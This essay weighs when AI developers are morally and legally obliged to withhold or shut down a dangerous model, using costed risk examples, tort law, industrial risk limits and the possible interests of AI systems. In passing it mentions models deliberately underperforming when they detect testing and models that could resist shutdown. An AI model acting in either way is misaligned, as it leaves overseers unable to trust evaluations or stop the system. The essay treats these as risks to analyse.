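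Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only if the act raises somebody's risk of harm in advance. When you go to the shops, you are about as likely to prevent a death in the distant future as to cause one, so you may go. This deals with the unforeseeable cases, but it doesn't help the developer, because a release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal accident raises people's risk. It doesn't excuse driving a car either, since driving raises the risk to pedestrians. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh treats applying the distinction to risk as a separate difficulty.

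Hansson's "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) gives a better account of driving. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, and holds that they may put you at risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians also ride in cars and ambulances and buy food that arrived by lorry. Most people gain more from a system that permits careful driving than they lose from the danger.

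A developer could say the same about its model. In the running example, users gain $2 billion, which would be 25 cents each if spread over eight billion people, twice the 12.5 cents at which the standard method values each person's risk. But only users receive the gain. If the model has 200 million users, they gain $10 each on average, while the other 7.8 billion people bear the same risk and gain nothing. The developer could answer that people who don't use its model benefit from many other technologies that once put somebody at risk. This answer has some force, but it relies on a system that shares risks and benefits fairly, and one company can't create such a system by releasing a product.

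The company could try to make the arrangement fair by compensating people. Paying everyone 12.5 cents in advance would cost $1 billion, its entire profit. It could instead promise to pay victims' families after an accident, but a million deaths at $10 million each would come to $10 trillion, far more than it could pay. The promise would be credible only if insurers or governments guaranteed it. Even insurance priced at just the expected payout would cost $1 billion. The company might recover part of this by raising its price, since users gain $2 billion beyond what they pay. So Hansson's criterion may allow a release, but only if the company and its users pay to compensate people for the risk.

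### When someone else misuses the model

Suppose the danger in the running example comes from a user who might build a weapon with the model's help. The company would then be enabling harm, and by Barry and Øverland's ranking it would have to sacrifice less to avoid enabling harm than to avoid doing it. But Barry regards knowingly giving people the means to do harm as a particularly serious way of contributing to it. His example is a country that sells arms to a dictatorship, which uses them to terrorise its own people.

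American law has a similar rule for suppliers. Section 390 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which Justia reproduces in a North Dakota case about a crane, concerns people who supply something to a user they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. AI developers rarely know this about a particular customer. A shop that sells millions of kitchen knives is allowed to sell them even though a few of its customers will certainly stab somebody. But the comparison is limited, because a powerful AI system might kill a million people and a single kitchen knife can't.

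A developer therefore still has a duty when others might misuse its model, but the possibility of misuse affects what it has to stop. If it can identify dangerous users or block dangerous requests, it can remove much of the risk without depriving everyone else of the model. It would have to withhold the model only if those measures left too much danger. Screening users won't help when the system itself may cause an accident.

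### When the weights are already out

A developer that has published a model's weights may no longer be able to stop the danger, and it can't have a duty to do the impossible. It may still have stronger duties than a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a woman who poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Jason Hanna argues that she must warn that person even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning. But she may not drive over an innocent person, even if that is the only way to reach the teapot in time and five people are about to drink from it. So letting your own earlier act kill someone seems worse than failing to save a stranger, but not as bad as killing someone now.

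Similarly, the developer owes more to the people its model endangers than other companies do. It should warn them, tell the people who defend computer networks what the model can do, and pay for some of the defences. Barry and Øverland make the related point that people who have already broken a strict duty must make considerable sacrifices to repair the damage. If the developer knew the danger when it published the weights, it did wrong by publishing them, and its inability to contain the model now doesn't excuse that.

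The developer may also run the model on its own servers. Suppose half the danger in the running example now comes from copies that other people hold. Shutting down the developer's service would prevent 50 expected deaths, worth $500 million. If the shutdown still cost $3 billion, it would cost six times the expected harm it prevents, rather than three times. In practice the cost would fall too, because some users would switch to the copies.

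### Continuing risks and product recalls

American common law generally does not require people to rescue strangers, but it makes an exception for dangers they created. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts may adopt or reject, states the exception in section 39. If someone's earlier conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm of a type characteristic of that conduct, they have "a duty to exercise reasonable care to prevent or minimize the harm". The duty applies even if the earlier conduct was lawful and careful. Engstrom (2025), in the legal review journal Jotwell, gives the example of Mel, who lends his neighbour a car on Friday, believing it is in good repair. That evening he learns that the brakes are faulty but says nothing. If the neighbour crashes on Saturday, Mel may be liable, although he did nothing wrong when he lent the car. A developer that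 discovers a dangerous flaw after a careful release is in a similar position.

If you take a friend to a basketball game and he falls down the stairs, you have no duty under section 39, because falling down stairs is not a characteristic risk of going to a game. When the duty does apply, it requires only reasonable care. A driver whose car stalls on the road must consider the danger to other motorists, but sometimes it is reasonable to stay put.

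It is also unclear how often courts would use the rule. In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk*, which Engstrom reviews, Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal report that 32 American jurisdictions have adopted it but that courts cite it frequently only in Texas and West Virginia. They suspect that many judges and lawyers don't know about it. Stapleton (2009) describes a broader rule in section 7 of the same Restatement, under which courts presume a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm. Arizona's highest court rejected this approach in *Quiroz v. ALCOA* (Caselaw Access Project) and held that the injured person must prove that a duty exists. But a court may not need a special rule. In *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, Abraham and Kendrick (2019) argue that duties arising from earlier risky conduct are ordinary negligence. On their view, a court could treat releasing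 a model and leaving it running as a single course of conduct, and ask whether the developer took reasonable care throughout.

The law is more lenient about recalls. Under section 11 of the Restatement's volume on products liability (1998), a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government directive specifically requires the recall, or if the seller voluntarily undertakes a recall and does it carelessly. Section 10 sometimes requires sellers to warn customers about a danger discovered after the sale. Neither section protects a seller from liability for selling a product that was already defective.

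The drafters had two main reasons for limiting recalls. Recalls are expensive, and manufacturers would be reluctant to improve their products if every improvement obliged them to take back older versions. They also thought that government agencies were better placed than courts to gather the facts and judge the wider effects. The first reason applies to a model whose weights are on thousands of strangers' computers, but much less to one that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can switch that model off without retrieving anything, and is still operating the thing that causes the danger. The second reason applies to both kinds of model, since a court may know little about who depends on a model and what they would lose in a shutdown.

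Even where the law imposes a duty, it may require less than the moral argument does. Courts usually judge reasonable care partly by comparing what a precaution costs with the harm it would prevent. In the running example, withholding the model would cost $3 billion and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so a court that made this comparison would probably not require the company to withhold it. But a $200 million filter that removed half the danger would prevent $500 million of expected harm, and a company that released the model without it would probably be negligent.

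## Whose costs count

Withholding the model in the running example would cost the company $1 billion and its users $2 billion. The company's prerogative, if it has one, covers only its own loss, so the users' $2 billion counts at face value.

The company also can't take credit for giving up what its users would have had. If withholding is generous, it is generous only because of the $1 billion the company itself loses. The $2 billion its users lose makes withholding worse.

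The users' gain also justifies some risks better than others. Suppose the accident could kill only the model's 200 million users. Each would face a 1 in 2 million chance of death, valued at about $5 by the standard method, in return for an average gain of $10. Most users would have good reason to accept. But in the running example the accident could also kill non-users, and the users' gain does little to justify to them the company's decision to put them at risk.

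Users also have a stronger complaint if the company shuts down a system they already use. Someone who never had the model loses only a possible benefit, but a clinic that scrapped its old software because the company promised to keep the new system running may be worse off than if the company had released nothing.

### When the users are defenders

Some people use AI models to protect others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search its code for security flaws. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that the latest version of Firefox fixed 271 flaws the model had found. An earlier Anthropic model had led to 22 such fixes two versions before. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from everyone, many of the 271 flaws would have stayed in the browser until somebody else, possibly an attacker,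 found them.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. But an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over the browser, and Mozilla generally doesn't test whether anyone could exploit a particular one. Mozilla was working with Anthropic on the project, so these figures are not independent.

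Withdrawing a model deprives defenders of what they would find with it but not without it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly 300 of them and other models fewer than 40. The loss would be smaller than those figures suggest, because without Mythos Preview the team would have used the other models more, and Mozilla says swapping models is trivial once the surrounding software exists. Mozilla also found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, although such people are scarce and work slowly. So withdrawing the model would probably have delayed many of the fixes without preventing them, though a delay can be dangerous if attackers are searching the same code.

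How much a software project loses when it can't use AI to search for flaws depends partly on how quickly it can repair them. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, writes that by late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97. He calls the capacity to sort and patch flaws the scarce resource. A project with a long list of unrepaired flaws loses little if it can't search for more for a few weeks, while Firefox, where more than 100 people contributed code to the effort, loses more.

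Krikorian objected to the government order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Krikorian argues that the order took tools away from defenders and added little safety, because similar tools were available elsewhere. He cites a British government test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. But these two arguments are in tension, because if other models are nearly as good, attackers and defenders both lose little when one is withdrawn.

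Krikorian needs to show that the model helps defenders more than attackers. He says that defenders are more numerous and better coordinated. Mozilla adds that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to find them all, so defenders gain most when finding flaws becomes easy. This is convincing for Firefox, which can repair hundreds of flaws in a month, but less convincing for a small project with nobody to write the patches, since an attacker with the same model could find the same flaws and use them immediately.

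Where a model does protect people, the deaths it prevents should be subtracted from the deaths it causes. Suppose releasing the model in the running example would cause 100 expected deaths but also prevent 40 by helping hospitals secure their networks. The release would cause 60 expected deaths on balance, so withholding the model would be worth $600 million instead of $1 billion. If the company could supply the model only to the hospitals' security teams, and this still prevented 40 expected deaths but caused only 5, it would save 35 lives on balance. Measured in lives, that is better than releasing the model to everyone or withholding it entirely.

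### Costs a company has made for itself

How much a stop costs a company can depend on contracts it chose to sign. In September 2026, Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's investor prospectus. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing with six partners over a decade, and about 80 percent of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to the Reuters report carried by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. By November, an amended filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this is not firm. Of the $895.4 billion total in a filing a few days earlier, about $213.8 billion was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió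 a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026).

Anthropic owes most of this money whether or not it stops, so these sums don't measure what a stop would cost. That cost depends on whether computers would sit idle. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* quotes the company as saying that it runs its computing as one shared pool and has more demand than it can serve. So if Anthropic withheld one model, it could probably use the spare capacity for others.

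Anthropic could survive halting all its models for a few months, but not for the worldwide moratorium, possibly lasting decades, that Barnett and Scher propose. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It owes $70.7 billion over the following year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If it spread the payments after the first year evenly, it would run out of money after about eighteen months without revenue, and sooner once it had paid its staff.

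If a company has a prerogative, a contract of this kind could also change how much danger it may impose on other people. Suppose that the model in the running example would earn $3 billion and need $2 billion of computing, which leaves the $1 billion profit. Suppose too that nobody else would rent the computers. If the company can cancel its contract, a decision to withhold costs the supplier $2 billion and the company $1 billion. If it can't cancel, the company loses the whole $3 billion. Once we add the users' $2 billion, the total is $5 billion either way. But with a multiplier of 10 on the company's own loss, the weighted totals in billions are

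cancellable: 2 + 2 + (10 × 1) = 14

non-cancellable: 2 + (10 × 3) = 32

The company must withhold once the chance of the accident exceeds 14 in 10,000 under the first contract, and 32 in 10,000 under the second. Signing the second contract would permit it to expose strangers to more than twice the risk.

Owing contract penalties does not seem to excuse a developer from shutting down a dangerous system. A haulier who can't afford the penalties for a late delivery still may not drive a lorry with failing brakes. He knew when he signed the contract that lorries break down, and the pedestrians he would endanger never agreed to it. A developer also knows that it may have to stop. An opinion article in Common Dreams notes that Anthropic's draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that could resist shutdown. More flexible contracts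 were also available, since Anthropic can largely cancel its agreement with Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice.

On the other hand, people often make choices that give them more to lose by doing their duty, and we accept the result. A pianist who has practised for twenty years may refuse a rescue that would crush her hands, even if someone who had never learned to play would have to attempt it. We don't think she should have stayed an amateur to have less to lose. Long contracts may also be a normal part of building AI models. EconoTimes reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows its revenue, and that it plans for unusually low growth so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. And if the company failed, many of the people who lost their jobs would have had no say in the contracts.

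The pianist is declining to help someone, and she had no particular reason to expect the call. The haulier is endangering people through the same business he signed the contract for. A developer that releases a dangerous model is like the haulier in both respects, but it is more like the pianist if somebody asks it to pay for defences against a rival's model. Signing contracts in good faith can therefore weaken a company's duty to help others, but not its duty to avoid endangering them.

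Sometimes people do wrong by putting themselves in a position where they can't meet a later duty. A surgeon who gets drunk while on call shouldn't operate, but she has already done wrong by drinking when patients might need her. Similarly, if a developer always knew it might have to stop, but signed agreements that mean it can't survive stopping, it may have done wrong by signing them.

Whether or not the contracts change the duty, they make a company less willing to fulfil it. Common Dreams argues that Anthropic's commitments create "a powerful incentive against any pause". It proposes a federal licence that would let the authorities order a pause regardless of any take-or-pay contract (one that charges for unused capacity). The contract could then no longer prevent a pause, but the company would still owe the money unless the law also suspended the payments, in which case the suppliers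 would lose it. A developer could instead negotiate a clause that suspends payment during a safety stop, though the supplier would presumably charge for it. A developer that could have bought such a clause cheaply and didn't has little ground to complain about the cost of its idle computers.

### The system's own interests

Shutdown or containment might also harm the AI system itself. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that making AI systems safe could gravely wrong any system that merits moral consideration. In their view, this includes any system with a non-negligible probability of being a *moral patient*, a being with moral interests in its own right. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary computer emulation of a human brain. Her developers deceive her with simulated worlds, alter her mind when she makes choices they dislike, block her attempts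 to leave and delete many copies of her. Emma is probably conscious and at least as able as an ordinary adult, and it would plainly be wrong to treat a human this way. Bradley and Saad think developers could wrong advanced successors of today's language models in similar ways.

Stopping any AI system could involve two of the wrongs they list, destruction and confinement. Self-defence can sometimes justify destroying a person, but they doubt that it would excuse Emma's developers. Many of the copies were too incoherent to threaten anyone. The later ones posed no immediate threat, so deleting them resembles assassinating innocent scientists because they might misuse their skills. The developers also knowingly created the danger, which makes self-defence a poor excuse.

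This is a serious charge against the developers, but it doesn't show that they should leave a dangerous system running. The strangers at risk didn't create the system and are still entitled to protection. Someone who breeds a vicious dog may have wronged the dog and still have to lock it up. Health authorities quarantine innocent people who carry a dangerous infection, and most of us accept this if the quarantine is necessary, humane and no longer than the danger requires. The comparison with the scientists is strongest when a system merely has the ability to do harm, and much weaker when tests show that it would probably use that ability.

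Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building such systems until they have solved these problems. Deleting an AI system might harm it, but deciding not to build one harms no existing system. The possible interests of AI systems therefore strengthen the case for stopping before they are built, even though they count against some ways of stopping afterwards.

They also make a reversible pause much better than deletion. On one standard account, death is bad for people because it deprives them of the good things they would have had. Deletion would deprive a system of its whole future, while a pause would deprive it only of some time, and perhaps not even that if it later resumed where it left off. But a pause that never ends is not much better than deletion.

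Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That may not protect everything that matters, because many copies of a model can run from the same weights, each with its own record of what it has done. If each copy is a separate individual, a developer would have to save those records as well. Saving them would usually cost very little compared with the $3 billion at stake in the running example.

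Sceptics reply that today's systems have no interests to protect. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many characters who beg for their lives, so a model's request not to be switched off is only weak evidence that it wants anything. Emma is a more persuasive case because her developers copied human brains. Companies might also use the supposed interests of their products as another excuse not to stop.

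The sceptics may well be right, but even a low probability that they are wrong could matter if there are enough copies. Suppose each running copy has a 1 percent chance of being a moral patient, and that deleting it would then be as bad as a human death, which the running example values at $10 million. The expected loss from deleting one copy is $100,000. For 10,000 copies it is $1 billion, as much as the expected harm from the accident. These numbers are guesses, and the $10 million figure is based on what people pay to reduce their own risks, so it may not apply to software. But the possible loss still gives a developer a good reason to save the copies, so that the stop is reversible. Saving them would avoid most of that loss, which makes it a poor reason not to stop.

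Bradley and Saad also say that a company is "not a welfare subject", so nothing can be good or bad for the company itself. If prerogatives belong to those with a life of their own to lead, Emma has a better claim to one than her developer. A prerogative might excuse her for not volunteering for deletion, but it wouldn't permit her to endanger strangers.

### Who should share the cost

If a high cost can cancel a company's duty to stop, other people might restore the duty by paying the cost. When the chance of the accident is 1 in 1,000, a company with a multiplier of 10 may release the model, because its weighted cost of $12 billion exceeds the expected harm of $10 billion. Suppose everyone in the world pays 12.5 cents to cover the company's $1 billion loss. Other people now bear that loss, so the company can no longer give it extra weight. The weighted cost of withholding falls to $3 billion,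 which is below the expected harm, so the company must withhold. Everyone else also benefits, because avoiding the risk is worth $1.25 to each of them.

Compensation can't do this when the chance of the accident is the original 1 in 10,000. It shifts the loss to someone else without reducing it, and the total loss of $3 billion still exceeds the expected harm of $1 billion. Compensation makes a difference only when the chance is between 3 and 12 in 10,000, because in that range only the company's extra weight on its own loss excuses a release.

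Some people would object that the public shouldn't have to pay at all. If your neighbour fills his garage with fireworks, you don't owe him the profit he loses by removing them. Payment could also encourage companies to build dangerous models so that they can be paid to withhold them. This objection is convincing if the company had no right to impose the risk, because then its duty never lapsed and payment isn't needed to restore it.

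An old rule of maritime law suggests when it is fair to share the cost of a shutdown. If a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the ship, the shipowner and the owners of the surviving cargo share the loss, because they all benefited from the sacrifice. But a shipowner whose own fault put the ship in danger generally can't make the others contribute. By analogy, a developer that finds a danger has a good claim to help with the cost of stopping if it could not reasonably have foreseen the danger, but not if it ignored warnings.

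Other developers would be natural contributors, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them. They could pay into a fund that covered part of a member's losses whenever it stopped for a good reason. Covering only part would leave each member with an incentive to avoid building models it would have to withhold. In the running example, a fund that paid half the company's loss would leave it $500 million to bear itself. With a multiplier of 10, the weighted cost in billions would be

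2 + 0.5 + (10 × 0.5) = 7.5

and the company would have to withhold once the chance of the accident exceeded 7.5 in 10,000, instead of 12 in 10,000. Users would still lose their $2 billion unless somebody compensated them too.

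## How great a risk must be before stopping is required

The thresholds calculated so far, such as 3 in 10,000 for a company with no prerogative, come from weighing the danger against the losses from avoiding it. Many safety rules instead set a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on other people, regardless of what would be lost by stopping.

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02, or 2 percent.

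Häggström warns against using such a number to judge each new model. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival's models too. If each release carries an independent 2 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 35 of them is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

and catastrophe is more likely than not. The total would grow more slowly if the releases shared a single danger. For example, if either all such models would turn on people or none would, surviving the first few releases would be good news about the rest.

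Aaronson's 2 percent was for a single bargain, not for each release, so the objection applies only to people who turn his number into a rule for releases. They could treat it as a limit on the combined risk of all releases, in which case each of 35 releases could carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700. But somebody would then have to divide the total among competing companies.

A 2 percent chance of extinction is enormous, even as a budget. With eight billion people alive, it means 160 million expected deaths, compared with 100 in the running example. The 2 percent figure is also only the risk that Aaronson himself would accept.

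### Limits for people and limits for accidents

Safety regulators have long had to set numerical thresholds for risks that some people impose on others. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does this. HSE sorts risks into three regions. It treats a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. In the middle region, people may take a risk for its benefits if they first reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. In the bottom region, HSE usually requires no further action to reduce the risk.

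For a member of the public, the top region starts at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the bottom region covers chances below 1 in a million. For industrial sites, HSE also regards the risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE calls these figures guidelines, and said in 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles behind them.

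In the running example, each person's 1 in 80 million chance of death is 80 times lower than the level HSE calls broadly acceptable, even if the whole danger falls within one year. HSE puts the yearly risk of death from electricity at about 1 in a million.

Taken literally, the accident limit would allow the release too, because 1 in 10,000 is below 1 in 5,000. But HSE wrote that limit for chemical works, and it would be absurd to treat a million deaths as no worse than 50. The simplest way to extend it is to lower the permitted chance in proportion to the number of deaths. A million is 20,000 times 50, so the permitted chance becomes

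1/5,000 ÷ 20,000 = 1/100,000,000

and the release is 10,000 times too dangerous.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, extended the limit in the same way for inspectors of chemical sites. Other countries' limits fall more steeply as the number of deaths rises. The Dutch limit, which Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues describe in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands*, falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009), a Danish report, found that European practice was converging on this steeper rule and on an individual risk limit of 1 in a million per year.

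| Test | Permitted chance per year | Chance in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a given member of the public, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 million |
| Death of a given person, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 80 million |
| A million deaths, British limit extended in proportion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| A million deaths, Dutch limit | 1 in 1,000 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

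### Why the two limits disagree

Both British tests start from the same 100 expected deaths. The individual limit divides them among everyone at risk, so with eight billion people each person's risk is very small. The extended accident limit caps the expected deaths from an accident at 0.01 per year (50 deaths multiplied by an annual chance of 1 in 5,000), regardless of how many people are at risk.

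The two tests roughly agree for a chemical works, but not for a risk to the whole world. If 5,000 people live near the works, 0.01 expected deaths gives each of them a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, which is inside HSE's middle region. Spread over the world's population, the same 0.01 expected deaths gives each person a 1 in 800 billion chance. An activity that gave everyone in the world a 1 in a million chance of death each year would be at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable region, yet would kill 8,000 people a year on average. Häggström gets the same 8,000 for a model with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction, and calls it "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

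The individual limit is therefore a poor test on its own for a danger that reaches everyone. Suppose the accident in the running example could kill only people in one city of two million. Each of them would face a 1 in 20,000 chance of death, and HSE would insist on precautions. If the same million deaths were spread over the whole world, each person's risk would be 4,000 times lower, though just as many people would die. HSE says that the total risk to a population can be unacceptable even when the average risk to each person is low. Jonkman and colleagues likewise say that an individual limit alone cannot prevent accidents with many deaths from happening too often.

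Anyone who extends HSE's accident limit to a million deaths is relying on one political decision about a much smaller danger. HSE based the original limit on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not be valid even for a burst dam, let alone for software.

The extension also assumes that a million deaths are 20,000 times as bad as 50. They could be worse, because a society can recover much more easily from losing 50 people than from losing a million. The Dutch rule reflects this aversion to large accidents, but it started as a rule for filling stations that sell liquefied gas. At a million deaths, its limit on the probability is so low that no developer could ever show they had met it.

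The company could reply that the limit is for a single industrial site, and that its model deserves a larger allowance because it serves 200 million people. To pass, the model would need the allowance of 10,000 sites. It is worth $3 billion to the company and its users, or $300,000 per site, and a major chemical works is worth far more than that to its owners and customers. So the reply justifies a larger allowance, but not one large enough for the model to pass.

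But the extended limit is hard to believe as an absolute ban. If the chance were 1 in 100 million, the release would cause 0.01 expected deaths, which the standard method values at $100,000, and withholding would still cost $3 billion. HSE did not treat its own accident limit as a ban. The withdrawn guidance said that HSE would not force a site to reduce a risk that was excessive only because of the number of people one accident could kill, and would ask the site to make cheap improvements voluntarily. The limit is more plausible as the point beyond which a company has to justify itself to somebody else, and the company in the running example is far beyond it.

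### Thresholds for AI systems

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung discussed how to apply such limits to AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They compared risk thresholds with *capability thresholds*, the capabilities at which a developer treats a model as too dangerous to release without further safeguards. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised choosing a tolerable level of risk, using it to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

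Developers had already begun using capability thresholds. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. A model's overall rating was the highest of its four ratings.

A model's capabilities are much easier to test than its probability of causing a disaster. A developer can give a model a hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but it can't observe a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. Ruling out a chance that high with 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 releases without a disaster.

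But a capability is only one part of a risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a competent group tries to build a weapon with the model, a 1 in 100 chance that it gets past the filters, and a 1 in 10 chance that the weapon then works. The chance of all three is 1 in 10,000. If the developer improves its filters so that the group's chance of getting past them is 1 in 1,000, the risk falls by a factor of ten, although the model is as capable as before. So a developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs strong safeguards, but not to judge whether the safeguards it has are strong enough.

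Häggström doubts that developers can measure even a model's capabilities. No finite set of tests covers everything users will try, and people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model might also do badly on purpose if it can tell it is being tested. In that case, developers can trust the tests only if they already know the model won't deceive them, which is part of what the tests were supposed to establish. These problems are a good reason to set capability thresholds well below the dangerous level. The tests are still useful, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can.

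The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) mostly follows the same approach. Companies that sign it define tiers for each serious risk, mainly by capability, and may add estimates of probability. They must leave a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the code sets no maximum probability of disaster, so the companies decide what is acceptable.

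The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't define this phrase and that experts have not agreed on a definition. Since the 1970s, nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it into smaller failures, estimating the chance of each and combining the results. This works when they can list the ways a reactor might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for unforeseen tasks. Jackson and colleagues compare two newer proposals. One estimates the harm from particular scenarios. The other links the steps towards a disaster in a network of conditional probabilities, which evaluators can update with new test results.

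Another approach is to treat some risks as intolerable without calculating them. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. But those treaties forbid objects, and a state can usually tell whether it has them. A rule against any chance of mass death from AI would forbid every powerful model. Forbidding a particular ability, such as designing a new pathogen, would be workable, but that would be a capability threshold that applies regardless of safeguards.

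### Deciding without probabilities

If nobody can estimate the chance of a disaster, a developer could compare the worst outcomes instead. The *maximin* rule tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who always followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule only where four conditions hold:

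1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes they can hardly accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.

Harsanyi's traveller is not in this position, because there are good statistics on plane crashes and the new job matters a great deal to him. The running example doesn't meet the first condition either, because the chance is set at 1 in 10,000. If evaluators couldn't tell whether the chance was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, the first condition would be met. The second and third plausibly would be too, because people can hardly accept a million deaths and would lose only money and convenience if the company withheld the system. If the accident is also a realistic possibility, then under Gardiner's principle the company should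 withhold it.

Maximin gives less guidance when caution could also end in catastrophe. In Aaronson's view, the campaigners who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but they increased its dependence on fossil fuels and so helped to cause the climate crisis. If withholding a model could also lead to mass death, maximin no longer clearly favours withholding it.

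Critics might also say that the fourth condition brings probabilities back in, since "realistic" seems to mean "not too improbable". HSE's policy on precaution suggests how to judge this without a number. HSE looks for good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote. The reason might be that the activity resembles others known to be dangerous, or that there is a sound theoretical explanation of how it could cause harm. It would not be enough that no one can disprove the scenario.

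HSE asks regulators to assume a credible bad case and prepare for it. If a chemical might cause cancer, they can regulate it as though it does. Similarly, if tests leave it unclear whether a model could help someone build a weapon, the developer can assume that it could and ask whether the safeguards would still be adequate. Precaution may therefore require the developer only to contain the model, rather than withhold it.

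### Tiny chances of vast harms

Relying on expected deaths instead of maximin creates a different problem, because counting future people can give even tiny risks enormous expected death tolls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If we count them, a 1 in a million chance of extinction means 10 billion expected deaths instead of 8,000. Bostrom's much larger estimates assume that people settle other galaxies or run minds on computers. On some of these, even a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths. Crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of global catastrophe than that, so anyone who took the calculation literally would have to avoid most ordinary activities.

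The calculation resembles Pascal's Wager, in which even a small chance of an infinite reward is supposed to outweigh everything else. Häggström takes the figure of 8,000 expected deaths seriously, but he will not forbid a release on that basis alone.

If developers could ignore any chance of catastrophe below some cutoff, such as 1 in a million, the cutoff would have to apply to all releases together. Ten thousand releases that each carried a 1 in a million chance would together carry a chance of about 1 percent. Aaronson's 2 percent can't be a limit for each release for the same reason.

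The source of a small probability also matters. An engineer who says that a part fails once in a million flights may have records of millions of flights. An estimate of 1 in 10³⁰ usually means only that nobody can prove the event impossible. Safety regulators routinely deal with probabilities like the 1 in 10,000 in the running example, so that example does not belong with the 1 in 10³⁰ estimate. It would if the only argument for the danger were that nobody had ruled it out.

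### Who has to prove what

Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a model. They create the danger, profit from it, and know more about the model than anyone else. If outsiders had to prove a model was dangerous, developers could improve their chances of releasing it by not looking for problems.

Aaronson puts the burden of proof on those who want to stop. In 2023 he noted that a hundred million people had signed up to use ChatGPT and that, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He argued that we should "hold our fire" until we learn more, and call a failure dangerous only when it actually harms somebody. Otherwise, he argued, the public will stop listening to experts who call every strange chatbot reply a danger.

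Waiting for harm before stopping makes sense when small accidents come before large ones, as with cars and power tools. It is much riskier when the first accident might kill a million people. A good safety record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If each release carried an 8 percent chance of disaster, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 35 releases safely. If each model is more capable than the last, the record of earlier models is even weaker evidence about the next.

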